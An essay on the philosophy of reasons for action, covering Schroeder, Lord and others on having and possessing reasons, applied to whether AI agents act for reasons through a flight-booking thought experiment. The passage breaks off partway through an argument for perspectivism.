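# Having reasons for action: what it requires, and whether artificial agents meet the conditions

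## Reasons, agents and learning systems: the basic terms

A reason for action is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. A forecast of rain is a reason to cancel a picnic, and a promise to visit your mother is a reason to go. In the eighteenth century, Hume and Kant argued about how far the faculty of Reason can guide conduct. Over the past sixty years, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), philosophers have turned from the faculty to the particular considerations that guide or justify what people do. Some came to the topic from the philosophy of mind, thinking that to act intentionally is to act for a reason. Others came from ethics, wanting to know what authority morality has over us.

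Most examples in this literature concern adult humans. Whether animals and young children act for reasons is a long-standing puzzle, and machines now raise a similar one. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that reasons guide the outputs of language models, the systems behind chatbots, arguing that learned, probabilistic mappings from input to output fully characterise how they operate. *Against Coercion* (2026) cautiously defends the opposite view, holding that current language models arguably show some responsiveness to reasons already, and that an agent can be responsive enough without always picking the best action. I suspect people could agree on every engineering detail and still disagree about this, because "guided by reasons" can mean several things.

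### Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons

Suppose Britain's finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a reason for her to introduce it. Philosophers call a fact that counts in favour of someone's doing something a *normative* reason. If she introduces the tax because it will reduce obesity, the same fact is also her *motivating* reason, the consideration for which she acts.

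If the Chancellor were corrupt, she might introduce the same tax because it would benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The effect on obesity would still favour the tax, but it would not motivate her. She would be motivated by the benefit to the company, which is not a normative reason for her, as Chancellor, to tax anything.

An *explanatory* reason is anything that explains why someone acted. Motivating reasons usually qualify, but so do many other things. The corrupt Chancellor's greed helps explain the tax, but her own greed is not a consideration she acts on when she decides to tax lemonade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction with Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. She is innocent, so there is no infidelity to favour any action. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, and the fact that he *believes*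 in it explains the killing.

A motivating reason can even explain very little. In *Stage Setting*, Logins (2022) imagines a recruiter who hires candidate A for A's skills, when candidate B is just as skilled and an implicit bias against B explains the choice. As the recruiter sees it, A's skills are the consideration behind the hire, but they arguably do nothing to explain why A got the job and B didn't.

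On an influential view held by Jonathan Dancy and others, these are three roles that reasons can play, and one fact can play all three at once. The distinction between normative and motivating reasons is widely accepted, but the one between motivating and explanatory reasons is a bit less secure. People who grow a beard on a whim seem to do it for no reason, although something explains why they do it. But Logins points out that if people can act for a reason without deliberating first, some actions done on a whim may be done for reasons after all.

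### Why normative reasons are facts

Most philosophers take normative reasons to be facts, on two grounds. First, we may cite the weather, a birthday or a wish to see red squirrels as reasons to visit the Isle of Wight, but we can restate each with a "that" clause: *that* the weather will be nice, *that* it is your birthday, *that* you want to see squirrels. Second, only what is actually the case can favour doing anything. If it is going to pour on Sunday, the weather does not support going then, however confidently you expect sunshine.

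A person who acts sensibly on a false belief seems to have had a reason of some sort. To account for such cases, philosophers commonly distinguish objective reasons, which hold whether or not the person knows of them, from subjective reasons, which depend on what the person believes.

Motivating reasons are harder to equate with facts, because people can act on false beliefs, as Othello does. Some philosophers conclude that he acts on a merely apparent reason. Others allow that a false proposition can be the reason for which someone acts, but they must then accept sentences that sound contradictory, such as Peter Unger's example of a man whose reason was that the store was going to close, when it wasn't. The disagreement is partly about words, and the term "consideration" lets us avoid that dispute. A motivating reason is a consideration for which someone acts, whether or not it is true.

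### Weight, and what weight is for

A normative reason contributes to the case for an action but doesn't necessarily settle whether you ought to do it. Suppose a joke is funny but would embarrass someone at the table. Its being funny is a reason to tell it, and the embarrassment is a reason not to. If the embarrassment matters more, it *outweighs* the humour, and you ought not to tell the joke. The humour is still a reason to tell it, even though the case against is stronger.

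In *Weighing Reasons*, Cullity shows where a simple account of how reasons combine needs repair. On this account, which he calls the Simple Picture, each reason has a direction, for or against, and a magnitude. You add up the magnitudes, and you ought to do whatever has the greatest balance in its favour. This works well enough for choosing a holiday, where you weigh expected enjoyment against cost.

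One problem is double counting. If my wife has gone into labour, I can cite that as a reason to drive her to hospital. I can also cite the fact that the hospital is a safe place to give birth, or that she is relying on me for transport. But it would be a mistake to add these up as three separate reasons, because each gets its weight from the same larger fact, that driving her there is the most convenient way to make sure she gives birth somewhere safe.

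How much a fact counts as a reason also depends on circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* distinguishes reasons from facts that matter only by affecting reasons. A promise normally gives you a reason to keep it, but coercion may *disable* the promise, so that it gives you no reason. An *enabler* allows a fact to provide a reason. A creature's sentience, for example, may allow its wellbeing to provide reasons, so that a benefit to a beaver counts but a benefit to a bacterium does not. Other facts make a reason stronger or weaker. Someone's need for help is a stronger reason for you to help if nobody else is around, and a weaker one if the trouble is their own fault.

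Sometimes there is no fact about which reason is stronger. I may have more reason to eat at Angela's than at Bernie's, and yet have neither more nor less reason to go to a Chopin concert than to eat at either. The concert can't tie with both restaurants, because then they would tie with each other. So we can't represent these comparisons by assigning each reason a single number.

The last complication concerns what weight *does*. Suppose you can save a child from a fire, but only at the cost of severe burns to yourself. Many people think you may save the child and also that you may stay back. If each option had one weight, the heavier would be compulsory (barring an exact tie). Some philosophers therefore give a reason two weights: a justifying weight, which helps make an action permissible, and a requiring weight, which helps make the alternatives impermissible. An action is then permissible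 as long as no alternative has a requiring weight greater than the action's own justifying weight. The encyclopedia entry illustrates this with invented numbers:

| Option | Reason for it | Justifying weight | Requiring weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the child | The child will live | 100 | 100 |
| Stay back | You avoid severe burns | 500 | 5 |

Staying back is permissible because 500 exceeds 100. Saving the child is permissible because 100 exceeds 5.

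A few philosophers think reasons are so unlike objects on a scale that we should stop talking about weighing them. I don't think the metaphor matters much here, as long as we accept that reasons compete and that a fact can count against an action that is still the right one.

Normative reasons play two roles. The first, which this competition serves, is to determine what someone ought to do, may do or must do. The second is to guide deliberation, since normative reasons are what it makes sense to attend to when deciding. In the joke example, the embarrassment plays both roles. It makes it true that you ought to keep quiet, and if you deliberate well, you will keep quiet *because* of it, which makes this normative reason a motivating one too.

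The roles seem to place different requirements on the agent. It seems a fact could help determine what you ought to do even if you knew nothing about it, but it can hardly guide your thinking unless you have some access to it. Some theories of what makes a fact a reason start from one of these roles, while others start from the agent's desires or from what is valuable. Some philosophers think the notion of a reason is too basic to explain.

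### A reason for you, a reason you have, a reason you act for

The subject can be split into three questions. When is a fact a reason for some being? When does that being have the reason? When does it act for that reason?

Suppose a block of flats is on fire. The fire is a reason for everyone inside to leave. One tenant is asleep and doesn't know about the fire, while two others smell the smoke. For Logins, possessing a reason means being in a position to use it in deliberation. In that sense, at least, the two who smell the smoke have the reason to leave and the sleeper does not. One of the two walks out, but only to get away from an argument with her brother. She has the reason and does what it favours, but she does not leave for that reason.

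English blurs these distinctions. A speaker can correctly say "She has a reason to leave" about the sleeper, meaning only that there is a fire. The first question is not trivial either. Engineers often build lifts that travel to the ground floor when the alarm sounds, but few people would call the fire a reason *for the lift* to go down. Something about the tenants makes them the sort of being for which there are reasons, and it is not obvious what.

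### How learning systems work

A *language model* is a neural network trained to continue text. The network consists of layers of connected nodes, and the strengths of the connections determine its output for a given input. (Engineers call these strengths "weights", a use unrelated to the weight of a reason.) In the first stage of training, an algorithm runs the model on a very large amount of text and adjusts the connections to reduce the model's errors, so nobody writes the rules by hand. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and complete tasks.

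Much of that further training is *reinforcement learning*. The model produces outputs, and the training process gives positive feedback for desirable ones and negative feedback for undesirable ones, which makes outputs like the desirable ones more likely. Sometimes the feedback reflects human preferences, and for mathematics and computer code it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is correct. Positive feedback is usually called "reward", but this reward is a signal that the training algorithm uses and need not be something the model wants.

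A *chain of thought* is the text a language model writes as working before its answer or action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answers "a sugar cube" and then explains away the clues that don't fit. With a chain of thought, a model checks a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues before settling on the coffee bean. Developers have found that training models to write out such steps makes them better at hard problems. The steps may not report what actually produced the answer, and researchers call the degree to which they do *faithfulness*.

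An *AI agent* is a language model or other learning system that takes actions in an environment, often through software tools such as a web browser, a file store or a payment form. A typical agent runs in a loop in which the model proposes a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input. *Against Coercion* contrasts such agents with a bare language model, which can produce deep rational analysis as text but does not carry out actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines AI agents partly by their pursuit of goals with little or no human oversight. That definition works well for engineers and regulators, but it does not settle whether such a system has goals, or is an agent, in the sense that matters to philosophers.

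### The flight-booking case

A traveller tells an AI agent to book her the cheapest flight to a city abroad. The agent can search fares, open files and pay. The cheapest flight has a layover in a country that requires a transit visa, which she does not have. A human travel agent who knew about the rule would count it against the booking. The case has four variants.

- Variant A: the visa rule is nowhere the agent can look. It is not in the agent's files or on any site the agent can reach, and nothing in its training covered it.
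- Variant B: the visa rule is in a file the agent has read.
- Variant C: the agent has read the same file, but the file is out of date. The country has dropped the requirement and the traveller needs no visa.
- Variant D: the visa rule is in force and the agent avoids the flight. It does so only because of a learned aversion to the airline.

"Read" means only that the file's text has been part of the model's input. An "aversion" is a disposition from training to avoid that airline's flights, whatever else is true of them. The input can be identical in B and C because the difference between them is a foreign country's law. In D, someone who saw only the final booking could not tell this agent from one that had avoided the flight because of the visa.

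## A reason for someone and a reason she has

A fire in a block of flats is a reason for a sleeping tenant to leave, but only the tenants who smell the smoke have that reason. One natural way to understand the difference is to compare having a reason with having an opera ticket. If you have a ticket, there is a ticket and you possess it. Likewise, perhaps, someone has a reason to do something when there is a reason for her to do it and she possesses that reason.

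Mark Schroeder (2007), in *Having reasons*, calls this the Factoring Account and argues that it is false. He points out that "having" doesn't always work the way it does with tickets. Your golf partner is whoever stands in a certain relation to you, not someone who is a golf partner independently of that relation. Schroeder thinks having a reason is more like having a golf partner.

### Ronnie, Bradley and Freddie

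There will be dancing at tonight's party. Ronnie likes to dance and Bradley hates it, but neither knows about the dancing. Schroeder takes the dancing to be a reason for Ronnie to go, but not for Bradley. A well-meaning bystander who knew all the facts would take it into account in advising Ronnie to go, but not in advising Bradley to. We would also expect learning about the dancing to motivate Ronnie to go, but not Bradley.

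Freddie likes dancing as much as Ronnie does, and he knows there will be some. The dancing is a reason for both of them to go, but Freddie stands in a closer relation to it, which has three marks:

- We can reasonably expect Freddie to go, or at least to feel some pull towards going, unless something else comes up. We can't expect this of Ronnie until someone tells him.
- If nothing else comes up and Freddie stays at home, we can criticise him. Ronnie is not to blame for staying at home, unless he is to blame for his ignorance.
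- If Freddie goes, the dancing can be the reason for which he goes. Ronnie might turn up as well, but not for that reason.

So far the Factoring Account looks right. Freddie meets every condition that Ronnie meets, and he is also aware of the dancing. To have a reason, it seems, is to be aware of a reason that was there anyway.

### What is Bernie's reason?

In an example Schroeder takes from Bernard Williams, Bernie has asked his hostess for a gin and tonic. He believes the glass in his hand contains one, but it is full of gasoline. This fact is an excellent reason for him to put the glass down, but it isn't a reason he has, because he doesn't know about it.

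Bernie shows all three marks of having a reason to take a sip. We can expect him to drink, at least until he notices the fumes. If he asked for a gin and tonic, thinks he has one, and feels no inclination to drink it, we can reasonably ask what is wrong with him. And if he does take a sip, he does so for a reason.

So the Factoring Account has to find something that passes two tests. It must be a reason *for* Bernie to take a sip, and he must *have* it in the way that Freddie has the reason to go to the party. Schroeder considers three candidates:

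| Candidate | Is it a reason for Bernie to sip? | Does he have it as Freddie has his? |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that he believes the glass contains gin and tonic | No | Not unless he also believes that he believes it |
| The belief itself | No | No |
| That the glass contains gin and tonic | No, because it is false | Yes |

The first candidate, that Bernie believes the glass contains a gin and tonic, doesn't count in favor of drinking, although we would cite it if someone asked why he drank. If the well-informed bystander listed the pros and cons of taking a sip, she would put "gasoline" under the cons, but she wouldn't put Bernie's belief under the pros, because his mistake doesn't make drinking gasoline a better idea. Nor would Bernie care that he has this belief if someone pointed it out to him, since he cares what he believes only insofar as it indicates what is in the glass.

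This candidate also has trouble with the second test. Freddie has his reason because he is aware of the dancing. If having a reason always works like that, Bernie must be aware of his own belief, and so must have a belief about a belief. But whether he has this second belief makes no difference to whether we can expect him to drink, or criticise him for not drinking. A defender could reply that you must be aware of some reasons to have them, while others need only be true. But then "having a reason" would no longer name a single relation, so it is hard to see why it should explain anything about what people do. This reply also brings back the looser sense of "has", in which even Ronnie has a reason to go to the party just because there is one.

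Someone might say that Bernie's reason is his belief, a state of mind, and not the fact that he is in that state. Schroeder thinks this amounts to the first candidate, because whenever we cite a thing as a reason, we could just as well cite some fact about it. And if people had their reasons simply by being in states of belief, Freddie's reason would be his belief about the dancing. Ronnie has no such belief, so there would be no single reason that existed for both men but that only Freddie had. That contrast made the Factoring Account attractive.

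The third candidate is the proposition that Bernie believes, that the glass contains gin and tonic. It passes the second test because Bernie stands in the same relation to it as Freddie does to the proposition that there will be dancing. It fails the first because it is false, so no bystander who knew the facts could put it on her list.

### Two relations, and how they might connect

Schroeder concludes that being a reason for someone is the objective relation, being a reason she has is the subjective one, and neither is a special case of the other. Ronnie has only an objective reason to go to the party, Freddie's reason is both objective and subjective, and Bernie has only a subjective reason to take a sip. Bernie's reason, that the glass contains gin and tonic, is false.

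I think the best argument for this is Freddie's case. He differs from Ronnie in believing that there will be dancing. Suppose the hosts have cancelled it without telling him. We would still expect Freddie to go, and could still criticise him for not bothering. So his belief sets him apart from Ronnie whether or not it is true.

It does sound odd to say that Bernie has a reason to take a sip when nothing is a reason for him to take one. Schroeder blames the double use of "reason", and he imagines questioning Bernie twice. Before Bernie learns about the gasoline, he says that his reason for sipping would be that it's a gin and tonic. Afterwards he says it would have been that he *believed* it was. He has changed his mind about the drink, but he needn't admit that he was wrong about his reason. He now avoids the first description because it would suggest that the glass contains gin.

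The two relations could still be closely connected, and Schroeder describes three ways in which they might be:

- Subjective reasons depend on objective ones. Bernie has a subjective reason to sip because, if what he believes were true, there would be an objective reason for him to sip.
- Objective reasons depend on subjective ones. There is an objective reason for Ronnie to go because, if he believed the truth about the party, he would have a subjective reason to go.
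- Both depend on something more basic. Schroeder reads Jonathan Dancy as holding that a consideration plays one role when it is the case and another when someone believes it.

Schroeder prefers the first, but his argument against the Factoring Account doesn't need it.

### Does Bernie only seem to have a reason?

Errol Lord defended the Factoring Account in *Having Reasons and the Factoring Account* (2010) and later built a theory of rationality around it. For Lord (2013), being rational is responding correctly to the objective reasons you possess. Possessing a reason requires, among other things, being in a position to know the relevant fact. Bernie can't know that his glass contains gin, because it contains gasoline, so he doesn't possess the reason he takes himself to have.

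This reply has considerable merit. It fits the philosopher Maria Alvarez's view that all reasons are facts, and it doesn't have to make Bernie irrational. Lord argues that systematically deceived people can act rationally even though they don't possess the same reasons as people who are not deceived. He also thinks there are more objective reasons than most moral philosophers suppose. A defender of the Factoring Account could therefore say that Bernie possesses some other reason to drink, such as the fact that he asked for a gin and tonic and his hostess handed him a glass.

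Comesaña and McGrath, in *Having False Reasons*, argue that no such substitute will do. They compare two cases in which Bernie can reach for either what looks like a gin and tonic or a bottle of good Belgian ale, and slightly prefers gin. In the first case the glass contains gin and tonic. In the second it contains only tonic, because the bartender forgot the gin. They use tonic instead of gasoline in case the high stakes affected what Bernie is justified in believing. They say that reaching for the glass is equally rational in both cases, and that the same consideration moves him. If acting rationally means acting on reasons that make the action rational, he must have the same reason both times. That reason can't be the fact that the glass contains gin, because it contains gin in only one case.

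Comesaña and McGrath raise two objections to the view that Bernie's reason is his evidence, such as the slice of lemon on the rim. First, Bernie doesn't think about the lemon; he thinks "gin and tonic" and reaches for the drink. Second, the look of the drink is a weaker reason than its actually being gin, so the certainty of good ale might outweigh it. It would then be rational for the deceived Bernie to take the ale, which seems wrong.

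I find the second objection less convincing than the first. Suppose Bernie values the gin and tonic at 10, the ale at 9 and plain tonic at 2. If his evidence makes it 95% likely that the glass contains gin, reaching for it is worth 9.6 on average, more than the ale. So evidence can be good enough to make the glass the rational choice in both versions, even if it is a weaker reason than the gin itself. But this doesn't answer the first objection, because Bernie is moved by the thought that this is a gin and tonic, and on Lord's view that thought isn't a reason he has.

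A defender might say that the deceived Bernie has an excuse for reaching for the glass, and that we mistake this excuse for rationality. Comesaña and McGrath ask what else it would have been rational for him to do. His only other option was the ale, and it's hard to believe that a perfectly rational person with his evidence and tastes would have taken it.

Comesaña and McGrath conclude that giving someone's reason normally suggests that it is true but doesn't entail it. If you tell me that Sally's reason for turning down a job was that she had another offer, I will assume that she had one, and you will have misled me if she didn't. This seems to favour the defender. But you can add, without contradicting yourself, that someone had misinformed her and there was no other offer. By contrast, "Sally *knows* that John broke the vase, but no one broke it" is contradictory. This difference weakens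 the complaint that false reasons produce contradictory sentences, though some people will still hear a contradiction.

This dispute matters a lot for Lord because he thinks possessed reasons also settle what we ought to do. According to Way's *How Important Are Possessed Reasons?*, Lord's view is that we ought, without qualification, to do what our possessed reasons decisively support. On this view, the gasoline has no bearing on what Bernie ought to do as long as he has no way of knowing about it. Yet a friend who had seen someone fill the glass would surely tell him that he ought not to drink. If we distinguish the two relations, we can say that he objectively ought to put the glass down and that he is not irrational for drinking.

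### Reasons to take a risk

The first of Schroeder's three connections, on which subjective reasons depend on objective ones, is popular. On the standard version, a consideration is a subjective reason for you to do something if you believe it and it would, if true, be an objective reason for you to do that thing. Wodak (2017) argues in *Can Objectivists Account for Subjective Reasons?* that this version goes wrong when people are uncertain.

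The standard version can account for some kinds of uncertainty. Baqir knows that a blue pill will cure his disease. He also knows that one of two other pills will cure him and improve his eyesight, and that the other will kill him, but he can't tell which is which. It makes sense for him to take the blue pill. On the standard version, this is because he believes that the blue pill will cure him, and its curing him is an objective reason to take it.

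Carla's case is harder. Without treatment she will die painlessly. A purple pill will either cure her or kill her painfully, and she justifiably gives each a probability of one half. In fact it will kill her. Wodak thinks that Carla has a subjective reason to take the pill, and that there is no objective reason for her to take it. This raises the question of what her subjective reason is.

The best candidate for Carla's reason to take the pill seems to be that there is a 50% chance it will cure her. But if there is such a chance, given her evidence, then this consideration is true. On the standard version, it would be an objective reason if it were true, so it must be one. Yet someone who knew that the pill was lethal wouldn't mention the 50% chance when advising Carla. The other obvious candidate is that the pill *will* cure her. That would be an objective reason if it were true, but Carla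 doesn't believe it.

If a consideration could be a subjective reason for anyone who gives it a probability above zero, almost everyone would have a subjective reason to do almost anything, since there is always some tiny chance that the act will bring about world peace. This looser requirement also gets Carla's reason wrong, because she is acting on the thought that the pill might cure her, not that it will.

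Wodak argues that misleading evidence isn't even a weak objective reason, so the 50% chance isn't an objective reason that the pill's actual effect massively outweighs. In Wodak's example, another patient, Anna, can take a pill that will cure her. If it will also make her slightly sick, that is a weak objective reason not to take it, and a fully informed adviser would count it. If she only has misleading evidence that it will make her sick, the adviser would ignore the evidence, however strong it was and however terrible the sickness it suggested. Schroeder isn't well placed to resist this argument, because he used the same kind of adviser to show that Bernie's belief that the glass contains gin is no reason to drink.

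Schroeder objects that the Factoring Account makes every reason you have a reason there is for you. Wodak points out that the standard version has the same consequence whenever what you believe is true, and it is true that there is a 50% chance. So Carla's case is a problem for the Factoring Account as well.

Wodak thinks the mistake is to derive a subjective reason for an *action* directly from an objective reason for the same action. He doesn't conclude that subjective reasons are independent of objective ones. We might do better to start with objective reasons for Carla's attitudes, such as how confident to be in each outcome and which outcomes to prefer, and work out from those what it makes sense for her to do. He leaves the details open. The standard version still works well for people like Bernie, who simply believe something false, but we shouldn't rely on it when someone is weighing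 chances.

### The visa rule

Suppose first that a human travel agent is handling the flight booking. In variant A she is like Ronnie. The visa rule is an objective reason for her not to book the cheapest flight, but she has no way of finding out about it, so we can't criticise her for booking. In variant B she has read about the rule and believes it, so she is like Freddie. In variant C she believes the rule in the file still applies, but the country has dropped it. She is like Bernie, except that her mistake makes her avoid something harmless.

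On Schroeder's view, she has a subjective reason in C to avoid the flight, namely that the traveller needs a visa, which is false. On Lord's view, she doesn't possess that reason, although she may possess another, such as the fact that the file lists a visa requirement. Either way, it can be rational for her to avoid the flight in C, as it is in B. If the file listed the visa requirement only as one that might still apply, she would have to weigh the chances, as Carla does.

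If the AI agent is back in her place, its input can be the same in B and C, so we should expect it to make the same booking in both, apart from any randomness in how it produces its output. If in B it believes that the traveller needs a visa, it presumably believes this in C too, and we can describe it just as we described the human. But a subjective reason requires belief, and Lord's kind of possession requires being in a position to know. These distinctions don't settle whether a machine can believe or know anything.

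The three marks don't settle the question either. We can confidently expect the lift to go down when the fire alarm sounds, but this doesn't show that it has a reason to go down. The other two marks are harder to meet. When we criticise Bernie for not wanting the drink he asked for, we are criticising how his wants fit with his beliefs, so we must already think he has both.

Variant A might be easier in one respect, because an objective reason doesn't require any belief about the fact that provides it. Ronnie had a reason to go to the party without knowing about the dancing. But the dancing was a reason for Ronnie and not for Bradley because Ronnie likes to dance. If nothing about the AI agent plays a similar role, the visa rule may be a reason for the traveller to avoid the flight without being a reason for the agent to do anything.

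## Knowing a fact and knowing how to use it as a reason

When there is an objective reason for someone to do something, she seems to possess it only if she also knows about it. Most of the debate has been over what "know about" should mean here. Lord (2013) tests the candidate meanings against the working assumption that you possess a reason for an action or a belief exactly when it affects how rational that action or belief would be for you. For example, a baby's crying helps make it rational for you to believe that she is hungry only once you can hear her.

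### How much access does possession take?

The least demanding proposal is that believing a fact is enough to possess it as a reason. Suppose a gambler is convinced, because a horse shares his daughter's name, that it will win, and suppose he is right. The fact that the horse will win is an excellent reason to bet on it, and he believes that fact, but his belief doesn't make it any more rational to stake his savings. According to Lord, Schroeder agrees that irrational beliefs don't improve anyone's position, but holds that the gambler still has the reason and that the irrationality of his belief deprives the reason of all its weight. Lord grants that this explanation is consistent, but objects that we no longer understand what possessing a reason is if a possessed reason can make no difference to what is rational.

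Requiring justified belief would deal with the gambler, but another of Lord's cases suggests that having a reason doesn't require belief at all. A father is reading a magazine at breakfast when his wife, ten feet away, tells him clearly that her schedule has changed and he has to collect their son from school. He is too absorbed to take it in, goes on believing that she will do it, and leaves the boy waiting. Lord thinks the father's belief is irrational from the moment his wife has spoken, so what she told him must already bear on what it is rational for him to believe, even though he neither believes it nor knows it. You could reply that the father is careless, not irrational, in which case having a reason could still require knowledge. That reply has some force, since his mistake was to stop listening, and his belief doesn't conflict with anything else he believes.

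Lord concludes that you need only be *in a position to know* the fact, which roughly means that you could learn it without a significant change in your epistemic situation. A review of Lord's later book, *The Importance of Being Rational*, gives the example of a boiling kettle. If the kettle is within earshot, you normally possess the fact that it is boiling as a reason to go and make tea, but you may not if it is in the building next door.

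Lord admits that the notion of being in a position to know is vague. The father is in a position to know about his son because he only has to attend to what he is hearing. A slip of paper inside a novel on Lord's bookshelf records that he ate pizza on a certain day in 2004, but that doesn't put him in a position to know it. A harder case is someone who walks into a well-lit room with her eyes shut. She seems to be in a position to know the colour of the walls, but she isn't on Lord's more precise definition, which depends on the beliefs and experiences she already has.

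Possessed reasons are objective reasons, and therefore facts, so a false belief can't give you one. It is less clear whether a belief that is true by luck can. Suppose a professor has a talk at four and checks a stopped clock that reads 3:55 when it happens to be 3:55. Her belief about the time is true and justified, but most philosophers would deny that she knows the time, because she is right by accident. Setting off for the talk still seems just as rational as it would be if the clock were working, which suggests that a justified true belief is enough to give her a reason.

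Lord has two arguments for the stricter condition. First, he wants to explain justification in terms of possessed reasons, so explaining possession in terms of justification would be circular. As he says, this argument is decisive only for people who also want to explain justification that way. Second, he thinks it would be arbitrary to add truth as an extra requirement on a justified belief, whereas knowledge already includes it.

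Any requirement that reasons be true creates a problem, as Bernie's gin and tonic showed. If the glass contains no gin, Lord has to explain Bernie's choice by a substitute reason, such as the look of the drink, which seems weaker. Lord answers that the competing reasons will be weaker too, so the balance of reasons will be the same. *The Importance of Being in a Position to Know* (Schroeder 2019) disputes this answer.

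Schroeder accepts this for someone whose whole life is an illusion, since all of her reasons are then substitutes. But Bernie is wrong about only one thing, so the reasons for choosing the ale keep their full strength. Lord's official position is to accept that, in such cases, two people with the same inner lives, the same pasts and equally reliable surroundings can differ in how rational they are, just because one belief is true for one of them and false for the other. That is hard to believe, and anyone who isn't committed to Lord's wider theory can avoid it by holding that subjective reasons, which may be false, determine what is rational.

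### Lois and the salmonella

In a case Lord takes from the philosopher John Broome, Lois has ordered fish for supper and finds out that it contains salmonella. She reasonably believes that salmonella is one of the many harmless bacteria in food, so she still intends to eat the fish. The salmonella is an excellent reason for her not to eat it, and she knows it is there, so she meets every condition discussed so far. But learning about the salmonella has not made eating the fish any less rational for her, so by Lord's working assumption she doesn't possess it as a reason not to eat.

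Giving someone more facts doesn't guarantee that she will use them. Someone who thinks access is enough might say that the real reason is that the fish will make Lois ill, which she doesn't know. That describes Lois fairly, but another diner could know that the fish contains salmonella and that salmonella makes people ill, and never put the two together.

Lord therefore adds a practical condition. In his 2013 formulation, to possess a fact as a reason, you must be disposed to *treat* it as one. He develops his account of treating from cases where something is missing.

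- Someone believes that a charity could save a child's life for a certain sum, and that this is a reason to give, but the belief makes him no more likely to give. He doesn't treat the fact as a reason, so his belief must at least dispose him to act.
- A neuroscientist implants a chip that disposes a man to turn on the air conditioner whenever he believes it is hot. The man loves the heat and wants to save on his electricity bill. He has the disposition, but he sees nothing in the heat that favours turning on the machine.

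Lord's solution is that you must also be disposed to count the fact in favour of the action when you deliberate, and that this disposition must explain why believing the fact disposes you to act. He doesn't require you to think "this is a reason", because he thinks his dog treats his call as a reason to come even though she doesn't grasp the concept of a reason well enough to have beliefs about reasons.

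On this version, some people escape criticism too easily. Bob, a sociopathic murderer, knows that stabbing his victim would cause her great pain, but he is not disposed to treat her pain as a reason not to do it. It follows that he doesn't possess that reason, and if he is depraved enough, he may possess no reason at all against the stabbing. Lord takes this objection seriously. He answers that Bob possesses decisive reasons to *start* treating her pain as a reason, so Bob is irrational for not doing so. But if Bob is indifferent to her pain, he could easily be indifferent to those reasons too. Lord suspects that such people have damaged rational capacities, which would exempt them from rational criticism altogether.

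In his 2018 book, Lord replaces the disposition to treat a fact as a reason with a kind of skill. On his view, you possess a fact as a reason to do something if you are in a position to manifest knowledge of how to use it as a reason to do that thing. This is a higher standard, because people can treat irrelevant facts as reasons, whereas someone who knows how to use a fact as a reason tends to get things right.

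Safaei (2024), in *Rationality and Responding to Normative Reasons*, says that you possess a fact as a reason when you are aware of it, have the general competence to respond to it as the reason it is, and are in a position to exercise that competence now. A skilled surgeon has the competence to respond to a heart attack by operating. But Safaei says that without the equipment, she doesn't possess the heart attack as a reason to operate, and we can't criticise her for not operating.

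### Is there a right way to use a reason?

Way doubts that we understand what "knowing how to use a reason" means. Using a reason to do something might just be doing it for that reason. But Lord has a competence in mind, so he must mean using the reason in the *right* way, and there doesn't seem to be a right way to use an outweighed reason. Suppose that Lois now understands the danger and leaves the fish alone. The fish would still be tasty, which is a reason to eat it, but eating it would be a terrible idea. She might give the taste some weight, or feel slightly tempted, but there would be nothing wrong with her if she gave it no thought.

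Ignoring a fact can't count as knowing how to use it, either, because reasons would then be far too easy to possess. The misinformed Lois gives no thought to the salmonella, which is appropriate given what she believes, so she would possess the very reason she was supposed to lack.

Lord could drop the talk of skill and define possession directly by what someone is disposed to do. Núñez (2020), in a review of *The Importance of Being Rational*, reports that the book explains the practical condition roughly as being disposed to do the thing whenever the fact is a reason to do it and you are in a position to know the fact. Way considers a similar definition, which adds a disposition to change course when the fact stops being a reason. He objects that this would be a bad disposition. To possess the tastiness of the fish as a reason, Lois would have to be disposed to eat the fish whenever its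 tastiness was a reason to eat it, which includes cases where the fish is full of salmonella.

Even if the well-informed Lois is also disposed to avoid salmonella, as a defender might reply, she may still act on the wrong disposition and eat the fish. We can expect her to leave it only if her dispositions are sensitive to how much each reason weighs.

So we might say instead that she must be disposed to eat when the tastiness is a *sufficient* reason to eat, and to stop when it no longer is. This is a good disposition, but Way points out that whether a reason is sufficient depends on what other considerations we include. The fish's being tasty may be sufficient if the only other consideration is that it costs $10, but not if we add the salmonella. We can't include every reason there is, because nobody can be disposed to respond to facts she has never heard of. Way thinks the only plausible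 answer is to include the reasons that she *possesses*, which makes the definition circular. A disposition to be moved in proportion to a reason's weight would have the same problem, if weight also depends on the other reasons.

Including all the facts that Lois is in a position to know would escape the circle, but it gives the wrong result for the misinformed Lois. She knows about the salmonella, so the taste is not a sufficient reason to eat relative to what she knows, yet she is disposed to eat anyway. We would have to conclude that she doesn't possess the taste as a reason to eat the fish, even though it is why she is about to eat it.

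Way still accepts Lord's case against purely epistemic accounts. Nothing Way says implies that Lois possesses the reason not to eat, so there must be some practical condition, even if nobody has defined it well. The circularity also matters less when we want to test for possession than when we want to define it. We can tell Lois that salmonella is dangerous and watch whether she pushes the plate away, then tell her that the kitchen has mixed up the orders and see whether she takes the plate back. To run this test, we only need to agree on which facts ought to make a difference.

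### Does what you ought to do depend on the reasons you possess?

Safaei retells a case from the philosopher Judith Thomson. Jenny gets home at nine every evening and flips the light switch in her hallway. One evening, through a series of coincidences nobody could have predicted, flipping the switch closes a circuit that releases a flash of electricity next door and badly burns her neighbour. Ought Jenny to have left the switch alone?

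*Objectivists*, including Thomson, say that what you ought to do depends on all the facts. *Perspectivists*, including Lord, say that it depends only on facts within your perspective, which for Lord means the reasons you possess. Distinguishing two senses of "ought" doesn't settle the dispute. As Way and Whiting (2016) point out in *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance*, someone who is deciding what to do asks a single question, "What ought I to do?", and it matters which sense answers it.

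One popular argument for perspectivism starts from the thought that reasons must be able to guide us:

1. If you ought to do something, you are able to do it for the reasons that make it the case that you ought to.
2. If you are able to do it for those reasons, they are within your perspective.
3. So if you ought to do something, the reasons that make this the case are within your perspective.

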